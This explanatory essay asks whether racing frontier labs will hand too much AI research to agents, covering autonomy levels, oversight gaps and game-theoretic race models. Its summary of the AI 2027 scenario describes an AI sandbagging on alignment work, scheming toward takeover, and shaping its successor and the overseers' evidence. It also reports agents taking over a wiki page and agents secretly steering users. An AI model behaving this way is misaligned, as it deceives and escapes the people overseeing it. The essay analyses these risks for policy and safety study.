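# Competitive pressure and the handover of AI research to AI agents

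## What it means to hand AI research to agents

AI research and development is the work of building and improving AI models. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and are known as frontier labs, or just labs. In the labs' early years, staff wrote the code and documents themselves, as at any software company. By 2026 the labs had passed much of this work to agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as code, files and other programs. An agent can edit a program, run it, read the error message, try again, and give part of the job to another agent.

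Delegation means giving an agent work that a person would otherwise do, along with some freedom over how to do it. Many businesses now delegate to agents, but AI labs are a special case because their work produces the next, more capable model, which can then take on more of the work. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes its end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic wrote that it had not yet reached that point. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

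Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the evaluation group METR, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and others argue that rivalry will push the labs to hand over more of this work than is prudent. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which part of the work they mean and whose interests we use to judge what is prudent.

### The work, from idea to model

The most useful list of AI research tasks so far is in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. O\*NET is a database that economists use to break about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to help here (one task is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software"), so Epoch AI listed over sixty tasks at a frontier lab and sorted them into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. The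 group calls its list a first attempt, based on reading and brainstorming. OpenAI has since used it to classify what its own agents do.

Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and a scoring program rewards the good attempts. To see how the phases connect, suppose a researcher suspects that a model learns almost nothing from problems it already solves every time, and proposes dropping them during training.

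Someone first decides whether the idea deserves people and computing power ahead of the other ideas in the queue. Designing the test means choosing which small model to try it on, what to compare it with, and what result would count as a success. Building the test means writing the code that tracks how often the model solves each problem, and assembling the problems themselves. Running it means launching the training on a cluster, watching for crashes, and noticing if the score is climbing for a bad reason. Analysis means checking whether the change helped or the new run just got a lucky start, and whether the model has forgotten the easy material. Finally, the researcher communicates the result to the team in charge of the main training run, and the idea returns to the decide phase. Far more is at stake this time, because the decision is whether to put the change into the lab's core model.

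OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly describes the company's research as a labor-intensive effort to get an improvement into a core model, where a failure at any step "can constrain the entire loop".

Most of the hours in the example go into building, running and debugging. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that this is typical of the field. He says AI mostly advances when people scale up a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and scale again, with a real conceptual leap only every few years. Choosing what to pursue takes little time by comparison, but it determines what all the other hours are for. So a lab could in principle hand over nearly all the labor and keep nearly all the important choices. That arrangement may not be stable, because whoever designs the test and analyzes the result also determines what the person making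 the choice sees.

### A ladder of research autonomy

Research autonomy is how much an agent does and decides in AI research before a person checks or approves it. Clark names two ingredients of delegation: confidence in the worker's skill, and confidence that the worker can act independently in line with your intentions. Autonomy demands more and more of that second ingredient as it rises, roughly in this order:

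1. Suggesting code. The agent offers a few lines and a person reads them, then pastes them in or doesn't. Anthropic's staff worked this way with early chatbots.

2. Completing a set task. A person specifies a job and gets back a result. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer pointed Claude, the company's model, at the problem. In about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging flag, a job that would normally have taken a person two or three days.

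3. Running unattended for days. The person supplies a goal, some constraints and a plan, and looks in now and then. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, describes this arrangement: the researcher inspects a report from time to time and adjusts the plan while the agent carries on. The guide also warns that an agent may spend too long on an unproductive direction, especially if the plan was thin.

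4. Checking other agents' work. At Anthropic an automated reviewer reads each proposed change to the codebase before it goes in. The company estimates that such a reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. The human reader moves back a place in the line here, and sees mainly what the automated check passes up.

5. Choosing which experiments to run. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents worked on an open safety problem: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97%, in 800 cumulative hours and for about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment. People picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did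 not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

6. Setting research priorities. The agent decides which problems deserve a team and a budget. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that its people still do this, and that they also decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote.

The order of these stages is loose. A lab can use agents as reviewers long before it lets one work unattended for a weekend. Agents can also have more autonomy in some tasks than in others, so a single rating for a whole lab tells you little. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report on an open model for mathematics and search, rates autonomy in the project's own workflow on a scale up to 5. Running experiments and deploying the model reached level 4, where an agent plans and iterates by itself within objectives that people set. Designing the model's architecture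 and its learning algorithms stayed at about level 2 and never got past 3.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at the safety organization Apollo Research, distinguishes direction-setting from authorization. Direction-setting covers the choice of both questions and experiments. Authorization means approving steps that would have severe or hard-to-reverse consequences if they were mistakes, such as an expensive training run, a deployment, or looser oversight of the agents themselves. An agent might choose experiments without any power to authorize. A person can also hold the power to authorize and barely use it. The paper cites a trial in which each person's AI agent had secret instructions to favor one option, and people picked that option in 86% of cases. If lab managers behave anything like that, agents could end up setting priorities without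 anyone having decided to let them.

### Heavy use and high autonomy

Agents can be used heavily with little autonomy, as when ten thousand of them each do a ten-minute job and a person reads every result. A single agent that picks the training method for next year's model has high autonomy, even though use is light. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, in which developers can vary how much the user has to be involved without changing the agent's capability. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends reporting autonomy separately from how capable a system is, how many agents are running and how often they err.

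Public discussion often confuses how much AI is used with how autonomously it works, partly because use is much easier to count. OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 agent-workdays for every human workday in November 2026 (an agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time), and Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. Both figures measure use. Epoch AI's rating scale is a better guide to autonomy. It runs from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it does a task end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks under close direction. At 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the output. Anthropic applied this scale to its own research in 2026 and found that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February.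 It found no measured part of the work in which Claude operated fully autonomously.

The 26% figure doesn't show that high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployments are increasingly passing to agents, as Pistillo and colleagues claim in their summary. A person still approves the output of a task that an AI "leads", and a single percentage for the whole company can't show whether the AI-led tasks are deployment decisions or database cleanups. Later in the paper, they describe decision-making as the least advanced part of the handover and say that people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, which fits the evidence better. But they rightly point out that a company-wide average could also hide a line of research in which agents already lead every task.

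Usage still matters for safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it gets. Agents that work fast and in large numbers produce more code and experiments to review, so the gap can widen even while every agent stays low on the ladder. It can also narrow if people use the time they save for checking, or if automated checks turn out to be good. Chan and colleagues therefore want labs to track the use of AI in high-stakes decisions separately from the overall extent of automation.

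### Imprudent for whom?

Over-delegation means more research autonomy than is prudent, and there are two quite different standards of prudence to hold a lab to.

Over-delegation can be judged by the lab's own interest or by society's. By the first standard, a lab over-delegates when it should expect to lose more than it gains from giving agents extra autonomy, given what it knows and what its rivals are doing. Its losses could include wasted computing power, subtle bugs in a core model, a damaged reputation or, at the extreme, an agent that tampers with the training of its successor. The second standard also counts the effects on everyone else. Harm from the lab's decision that falls on others rather than on the lab is called an external cost.

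A decision can easily meet the lab's standard but fail society's. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page of a German wiki and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it. Nobody has published what the episode cost or what the agents' freedom was worth to OpenAI, so the following example of a similar case uses made-up numbers. A lab lets its agents run over a weekend with open access to the web. This saves $1 million of research time, and the lab expects about $100,000 of trouble for itself, so going ahead makes sense for the lab. But if the agents are also expected to do $2 million of damage to other people's websites, the expected result for the world as a whole is a loss of $1.1 million. The lab calculated its own costs correctly but left out the damage it doesn't pay for. If it had to compensate the website owners in full, the two standards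 would give the same answer.

Delegating research to agents can also benefit people outside the lab. OpenAI argues that automated research could help solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals people intend, and could help build defenses against dangerous AI. To the extent that this is true, a lab that considers only its own gains and losses might delegate too little. Anyone who says that labs delegate too much for society's good is therefore claiming that the harms to others outweigh the benefits, and a harmful incident isn't enough to show that.

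### Four claims and three positions

The thesis that racing labs will over-delegate bundles together four claims:

1. Labs are delegating research to agents fast.
2. They are delegating high-level decisions, as well as tasks.
3. The amount they delegate is imprudent, for themselves or for society.
4. Rivalry is the cause.

Any of these could be true while others are false. Labs might hand over coding very quickly but keep every important decision. Or they might delegate decisions too, and be right to do so because the agents make good ones.

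Cotra, Kokotajlo and others think a lab afraid of falling behind will give its agents more autonomy than is prudent, over decisions as well as tasks. A second group replies that organizations adopt new tools slowly, so delegation will lag well behind what agents can technically do. A third replies that handing work to an unreliable agent does a company more harm than good, so even a purely selfish lab has good reason to hold back.

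The two replies apply to different parts of the thesis. Slow adoption counts against the claim about speed and the prediction that labs will soon hand over decisions as well as tasks, but it has little bearing on whether a given amount of delegation is wise. The harm that unreliable work does to a lab counts against the idea that labs will delegate to their own detriment. This gives everyone else weaker protection, because a selfish lab holds back only to avoid errors it expects to suffer from itself.

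The claim about rivalry could be false even if the other three are true. A lab with no competitors would still want its research done faster and more cheaply, and it might hand over too much because agents are useful and their failures are hard to see. In that case, an agreement among the labs to slow down would not address the cause.

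## The argument that racing labs will delegate too much

People who think rivalry will lead labs to delegate too much broadly agree on how it would happen. Agents speed up research, but having people check the agents' work slows it down again. A lab with a rival close behind is therefore tempted to check less, and so is the rival. But Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and others who hold this view give reasons for different parts of it, and none of them gives much support for some parts.

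### From a working assumption to a prediction

In 2022 Cotra published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, a post about an imaginary company, Magma, that trains one very capable model, Alex, and sets copies of it to work on science and technology. She argued that an AI takeover, meaning a coup or uprising by AI systems, would be more likely than not under three simplifying assumptions. One, which she called "racing forward", was that AI companies would aggressively train the most powerful models they could, without pausing before those models could defeat all of humanity. The other two were that the training method would keep working at larger scales, and that companies would take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover.

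Cotra assumed that labs would race, but she said explicitly that this was not because she believed they would. Conversations about takeover kept turning into arguments about how people would respond to warning signs, and she wanted to set that question aside and see what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent takeover. Anyone who cites her post as an argument that labs will race has therefore misread it.

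Cotra said in passing that she was "substantially less optimistic" than the many safety researchers who hoped labs would advance until they reached a danger zone and then become careful. If enormously powerful AI was possible, she expected that someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, would race to build it, and that everyone would feel "at least some pressure to beat them to it". She put off explaining her reasons. She also thought people could coordinate to be more careful, given a lot of preparation and more agreement about the risks.

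The post better explains how a company that cares about safety could still hand over too much by society's standard. Ordinary safety work fixes faults that would drive customers away, such as a model erratically deleting a codebase. Once those faults are fixed, the model looks safe and the company has strong commercial reasons to deploy it. In the story, copies of Alex then speed up research so much that people lose track of how the copies get their results, and can only reward them for results that look good overall.

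By October 2025, Cotra was making the case about rivalry directly. In an interview recorded that month with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, started from the labs' own safety plans. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all intend to have AI systems do a growing share of the work of making later systems safe. Cotra is fairly optimistic about this idea, but she worries that nobody will know at the start whether the agents can be trusted. If people check everything the agents do, progress slows to the speed of the checking. If they don't, they may have handed the agents the power to take over. She proposes finding techniques that let people rely on an agent's output without redoing its work, including better ways to constrain agents and to understand what goes on inside them.

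Cotra thought the most likely reason for the plan to fail was that the labs wouldn't try hard enough. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, had expected her to say that alignment would turn out to be extremely hard. The labs haven't committed any particular share of their AI labor to safety, and at the crucial moment they will face "tremendous pressure" from competitors to stay ahead. She guessed that a lab with AI labor equal to 100,000 very smart people might have only 100 of them working on safety.

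That figure is a guess with no calculation behind it. It also concerns how a lab allocates its agents, not how closely it checks them. But a lab that skimps on safety research will have fewer efficient ways to check its agents, which makes Cotra's dilemma harder to escape.

Cotra gave several reasons why a lab wouldn't fix this by itself. The leading company has a narrow self-interest in continuing, because if it alone slowed down, a competitor could catch up. She expected the top labs to be within a month of each other when AI begins to automate much of AI research, since none of them seems to have much protection against competition. She added that the gaps might widen later if a small head start in self-improving research compounds. An agreement among labs to spend half their computing power on safety would probably face antitrust problems. A government that imposed the same rule would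 need inspectors who could tell safety research from other work.

Cotra also proposed watching for the problem by tracking the share of proposed code changes that AI both mostly writes and mostly reviews. Labs often announce how much of their code AI writes, but she prefers this measure because it shows how far a lab defers to its agents as well as how capable they are. She reasoned that research can't go extremely fast while people still do most of the approving and managing, so a lab heading for extreme speed would have to let this share rise. What Anthropic has published about Claude's coding and its automated reviewer gives part of this information, but it doesn't show how many code changes a person still reads properly.

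### A story of the handover, month by month

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes the same dilemma at a fictional lab. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. The lab, OpenBrain, has a lead of three to nine months in late 2025. It focuses on models that are good at AI research because it wants to beat its American competitors and China's leading company, DeepCent. *AI 2027* tracks the handover with a "progress multiplier", the number of weeks of unaided algorithmic progress that the lab makes in one week with AI's help.

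In early 2026, OpenBrain's model, Agent-1, multiplies the pace of progress by 1.5. It codes very quickly but loses track during long tasks, so it needs careful management. A year later, Agent-2 can triple the pace, and each researcher in effect manages a team of agents. Agent-2 designs and runs experiments almost as well as the best human engineers, but it is only as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist at judging which experiments are worth running, so people still have an important job.

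Agent-3 takes over the coding in March 2027. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. The multiplier rises only to 4, because coding was only one of the limits on research. OpenBrain therefore trains Agent-3 in its weaker skills, including choosing what to study. By June the multiplier is 10, and the agents are organized like a company inside OpenBrain, with divisions and managers. People give high-level feedback and spend most of their time trying to keep up with the results, but research would still slow by half without these people.

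OpenBrain's leaders also start to consult Agent-3 about strategy. They are skeptical at first, but its advice on short-term decisions turns out well, and they gradually defer to it more. This is the clearest point in the story where the company hands over decisions as well as tasks, and the deciding factor is Agent-3's good track record rather than rivalry.

Human checking has already fallen behind by April, when people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. OpenBrain has Agent-2 help them, which makes the workload bearable but leaves a weaker model supervising a stronger one. In September, Agent-3 likewise monitors the new Agent-4. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any human. The company now makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week, and its staff oversee the agents roughly as a board of directors oversees a company.

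Researchers then find that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Probes, which are tools for detecting what a model is thinking about, keep picking up thoughts of deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Company leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent, which got hold of Agent-2 through Chinese spies, is only two months behind. OpenBrain would also lose a year of ordinary algorithmic progress by pausing for a week in September 2027, whereas it would have lost a week and a half in early 2026.

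After a whistleblower goes to the press, the White House sets up a committee of company leaders and officials to oversee OpenBrain. Some researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. The CEO suggests adding safety training and improving monitoring while continuing at almost full speed. The AI Futures Project wrote two endings, which diverge at the committee's vote.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4, and Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees evidence that will persuade it to grant Agent-5 more autonomy. When China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" In 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

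In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the copies' shared memory, brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, and questions copies of Agent-4 separately until their stories conflict. It then shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, a model that reasons in readable English. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and OpenBrain loses its lead. The American government helps by effectively closing the projects of the five trailing American labs and selling OpenBrain most of their computing power. DeepCent suspects that its own model has the same flaw as Agent-4. It can't slow down without falling further behind, so it adopts a quick alignment method that seems good enough to everyone in the room.

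So even in the more hopeful ending, the leader loses its position by being cautious, and OpenBrain recovers only because the state removes its domestic rivals. Those rivals had not been much of a threat. In July 2027 they are about six months behind and lobbying for rules to slow OpenBrain down. The committee is worried about a Chinese competitor, whereas Cotra was mostly thinking of companies chasing each other.

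*AI 2027* is a scenario, and a story in which a race ends badly is not evidence that a real race would. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that each step was the authors' best guess at the most likely continuation. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took feedback from over 100 people, which may well have removed some implausible steps. But they still chose the two-month lead, the ambiguous evidence and the margin of the vote. With a one-year lead, or one unmistakable act of sabotage, the same committee could easily have decided differently. The authors also think events in 2027 could plausibly go about five times faster or slower than in the story. The scenario is most useful as an account of how fairly sensible people might keep using an agent they have reason to distrust, if their lead is short and the evidence is weak enough to argue about.

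### Later dates and a different plan

When Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that matches people across the board, but their median dates were somewhat later. They have kept revising those dates. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave new dates for the "automated coder" milestone, which a lab reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

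Their main evidence was METR's measure of how long a coding task AI can handle, based on the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months and Lifland every 4.5, down from their earlier estimate of 5.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the bar for an automated coder from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, at 80% reliability. They judged that events were moving roughly 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which would put the milestone in 2028. In August the AI Futures Project updated its forecasting model to include AI revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up coding.

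These updates concern how soon agents will be extremely useful. The automated-coder test measures how much a lab depends on agents, and a lab could pass it while people still chose every experiment and read every important result. If the date is earlier, labs will be tempted to cut back on checking sooner, but we can't tell from time horizons whether they will do so.

In July 2026 the group moved from prediction to advice with *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). They want the American and Chinese governments to step in, and superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, to arrive in 2040 instead of 2030. According to 80,000 Hours' summary, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries would make a verified deal banning runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves AI faster and faster. They would use the extra decade to solve alignment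 and spread the technology's power widely. The plan would also force the labs to be more transparent, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The plan fits the diagnosis, because if a lab that slows down alone loses its place, any slowdown has to bind its rivals too, including those in China. Many lab employees want something similar. IFP, a think tank, counted over 1,300 who asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination.

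### Competition without a plot

The danger in *AI 2027* comes from a model that schemes against its makers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that competition could push people aside without any scheming or sudden jump in AI capabilities.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. They think people's deliberate steering, by voting or choosing what to buy, matters less than the fact that these institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, much of that need disappears. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention because they hardly tax them.

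Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would push companies to hand control to AI. As AI gets better at choosing investments and running supply chains, a company that insists on strict human oversight will probably be at a serious disadvantage against one that gives AI substantial control, and may be unable to compete at all. Countries face a similar choice over defense and economic planning. The argument is based on what AI could do, rather than on cases of companies that lost out by checking too much.

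This mechanism is more robust than Cotra's in one way, because it doesn't require anyone to make a bad decision. If cautious companies shrink and incautious ones grow, the typical company becomes less cautious even if no manager changes their mind. But this kind of selection works best with many competitors and plenty of time. Only a handful of labs can train the most capable models, and a race lasting a few years may end before a cautious lab goes out of business. Competition among the labs would therefore have to work mainly through leaders' fear that they will lose unless they cut back on checking.

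*Gradual Disempowerment* also describes how companies could delegate too much by society's standard without delegating too much by their own. Each company might be right to let AI make a decision, because the AI makes it better and the company profits, but the combined effect of these choices harms everyone. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions won't be enough. They don't expect regulation to solve the problem either, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profits on influencing governments and public opinion.

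### The argument in five steps

With the stories removed, the argument about labs looks like this:

1. Agents speed up AI research, and they speed it up more when they have more autonomy.
2. Checking the agents' work takes back part of the speed.
3. A lab that checks more than its rivals therefore falls behind them.
4. No lab will accept falling behind on its own.
5. So labs reduce their checking below the level that is safe.

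Kokotajlo and his co-authors do the most to defend the claim that agents speed up research. They estimate the size of the effect at each stage and allow for bottlenecks, so they estimate that hundreds of thousands of superhuman coders would only quadruple the pace. Cotra had less evidence in October 2025. The best trial she could cite, by METR, found that AI tools had slowed software developers down, although she didn't expect that to last. By 2026 many examples showed AI speeding up work, such as the two-hour debugging job at Anthropic.

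Cotra's strongest argument is about the time it takes to check agents' work, and an example with made-up numbers strengthens it. Suppose a project would take people 100 days. Agents do it in 10, and people then spend 30 days checking the result, for a total of 40. If a new model cuts the agents' part to one day, the total falls only to 31 days. But if the lab keeps its old model and halves the checking, the total falls to 25. Once agents are fast, a lab can save more time by cutting back on checks than by making the agents ten times faster.

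A lab that does more checking won't necessarily fall behind, because mistakes take time too. A lab that misses a subtle bug in its core model might lose more weeks than it saved by checking less. The argument holds only if unchecked mistakes take up less time than the checks would, and its supporters mostly take this for granted. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to giving a reason, since they expect AI eventually to make better decisions than people do. They may be right about the long run, but that is weak evidence about the agents labs have now.

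The claim that no lab will accept falling behind began as an assumption. Cotra gave no reasons for her pessimism in 2022, but by 2025 she had some decent ones: the leader's self-interest, the antitrust problem, and the difficulty any large corporation has in abruptly changing what it does. The race ending of *AI 2027* was written first because it seemed the most plausible. In the other ending, OpenBrain gives up its lead under heavy public pressure and out of fear of its own model, so even *AI 2027* seems to allow that a lab could do this. How much caution a lab will give up presumably depends on how close its rivals are and how bad it would be to lose, which formal models of races can make more precise.

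The first four steps show that a race makes labs check less than they otherwise would, but they might still check enough. To conclude that racing labs will delegate unsafely, the argument also needs the premise that safe checking takes more time and effort than they are willing to spend. Cotra's 2022 post gives a reason to think it might. Training rewards a model for behavior that looks good to people, so a capable model could learn to deceive them, and a casual check would then find nothing wrong. But she also told 80,000 Hours that she was "reasonably bullish" about using control techniques, which limit the harm an untrustworthy model can do, to get useful work out of early systems.

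In *AI 2027*, checking takes surprisingly little computing power. The AI Futures Project estimates that a monitor needing a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4 could cover a tenth of Agent-4's computations using 1% of OpenBrain's total. At that rate, covering all of them would take about 10%, which a lab might accept even in a tight race. OpenBrain's monitors fail because Agent-4 is much smarter than they are, and having them read more wouldn't necessarily help. Extra time would help OpenBrain mainly if it used that time to build a better way of checking, as it does in the slowdown ending.

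## How a race changes the amount a lab delegates

Economists and other theorists have used mathematical models of AI races to work out more exactly how much caution a lab will give up to stay ahead. Most of these models treat caution as a single quantity and leave out agents. But checking an agent's work is a form of caution that takes time, so much of the reasoning also applies to a lab deciding how much research to hand over.

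### Racing to the precipice

Many later models respond to *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Only the winner can cause a disaster. Its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 causes a disaster 30% of the time.

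A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it places on a rival's success depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth the safety level times the enmity. But the cut also adds risk to the races the team would have won anyway, which are one in n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals µ / (enmity × n). If that exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety.

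With µ and enmity both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions, while five teams still face a 60% chance of disaster. A higher µ makes everyone safer because the outcome of the race then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

Today's labs are closer to another version, in which every team knows every other team's capability, although real labs can test only the models their rivals release. In this version the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity. If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake, the runner-up would have to go down to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it gets a 60%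 chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options are worth 0.3 on average, so the runner-up gains nothing by lowering its safety level to overtake. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader would choose a safety level of only 0.3. Halving the lead also halves the leader's safety level.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, their formulas give no risk of disaster if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows only its own capability, and about 42% if everyone knows everything. More teams usually mean more danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

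The finding about information depends partly on the assumption that the highest score wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* covers races in which a small advantage only improves the odds. Races are usually more dangerous when small leads count for more. Learning about rivals can raise or lower the risk, because competitors compete harder when they discover that they are close and less when they discover that they are far apart. The 2013 model therefore doesn't show that labs should keep their capabilities secret.

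*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, each firm puts a larger share into speed when more firms compete. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

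### Why firms automate more than is good for them

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) study how many workers ordinary companies replace with AI. In their model, each of N identical firms chooses what share of its tasks to automate. Every automated task saves the firm money, although each one is harder to fit into the business than the last. Workers who lose their jobs spend less. Because the firms all sell into the same market, they share the lost sales equally, so a firm with six rivals keeps all the savings from its automation but bears only a seventh of the sales lost as a result.

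Each firm therefore automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, where N is the number of firms, s is the saving per task, ℓ is the lost sales per task, and k measures how quickly integration gets harder. The share that would maximize the firms' combined profits is (s − ℓ)/k. In one illustration, AI costs 30% of a wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the firms' products. With seven firms and k equal to one wage, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all of them would earn more at 35%, the share a monopolist would choose. As the number of firms grows, the automated share approaches 70%.

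A firm's best choice here is the same whatever its rivals do, so the problem remains even if every owner foresees it. An agreement would help only by making its members consider each other's losses, and they would have a reason to break it. If six of the seven firms agreed to maximize their joint profits and kept their word, they would still automate 40% of their tasks, because they would ignore the seventh firm's losses. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that, of the policies they considered, only a tax on each automated task would fully correct the problem.

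The harm in this case doesn't carry over to AI labs, because a lab that gives its research to agents isn't impoverishing its own customers. An extension of the model fits labs better. In it, AI also produces more per task than a worker does, so each firm expects to take market share from the others by automating faster. When they all automate faster, nobody's share changes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, and it could easily occur among labs that delegate to get ahead of each other.

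### An illustrative model of two labs

A small model with made-up numbers shows how this would work for delegation. Two identical labs each choose an amount of delegation, d, between 0 (people do all the research) and 1 (agents do all of it, unchecked). If the other lab chooses D, a lab's payoff is

b × d + r × (d − D) − L × d²

- b is the direct benefit of delegating, which the lab would want even if it had no rival.
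- r is the value of getting ahead by delegating more than the other lab.
- L is the lab's own loss from agents' mistakes. It multiplies d² because a sensible lab hands over the safest work first, so its losses grow faster than its delegation.

Each lab's delegation also costs outsiders E × d², which appears in neither lab's payoff.

Let b and r both be 2, and L and E both be 4. With each small increase in delegation, the lab gains b + r, or 4, per unit and loses 2 × L × d, or 8d. The lab delegates more until the gain equals the loss, at d = (b + r)/2L = 0.5. D isn't in this formula, so the lab chooses 0.5 whatever its rival does.

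When the labs delegate equally, neither gets ahead and the r term is zero. If they could make a binding agreement, they would therefore each delegate b/2L = 0.25, the best amount for both. Someone who also counted the harm to outsiders would choose b/2(L + E) = 0.125.

When both labs delegate at a level of 0.25, each gets a payoff of 0.25. When both delegate at 0.5, each gets zero, so competition has eliminated their entire gain from using agents. Neither lab can fix this alone, because if one stays at 0.25 while the other goes to 0.5, the cautious lab gets −0.25 and its rival gets 0.5. Outsiders lose four times as much when both labs are at 0.5 as when both are at 0.25.

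So a lab can delegate more than is good for the labs as a group without making a mistake by its own standard. Given what its rival is doing, 0.5 is its best choice, so telling it to consider its own interests more carefully would not change how much it delegates.

The harm to outsiders separately accounts for the gap between 0.25 and 0.125, which an agreement between the labs wouldn't close. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) describes a related problem in a whole economy, where AI agents may divert computing power from the work their owners want. Investors consider the output they would lose to their own agents but ignore how their investment adds to the risk of a loss that hits everyone, so they can invest too much in AI. Pinter also constructs a two-sector example in which they invest too little in one sector, so an external cost doesn't always mean there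 is too much of the activity.

In the two-lab example, rivalry accounts for two thirds of the gap between 0.5 and 0.125, but that share depends on the numbers chosen. Rivalry plays an even larger role in the more detailed model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which is calibrated so that racing labs put half their computing power into research. In that model, removing the contest between labs closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordinating.

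### Unreliable agents and mistaken labs

The results change a good deal with different assumptions about the agents:

| Assumption | What racing labs choose | Best for the labs jointly | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 2, r = 2, L = 4, E = 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
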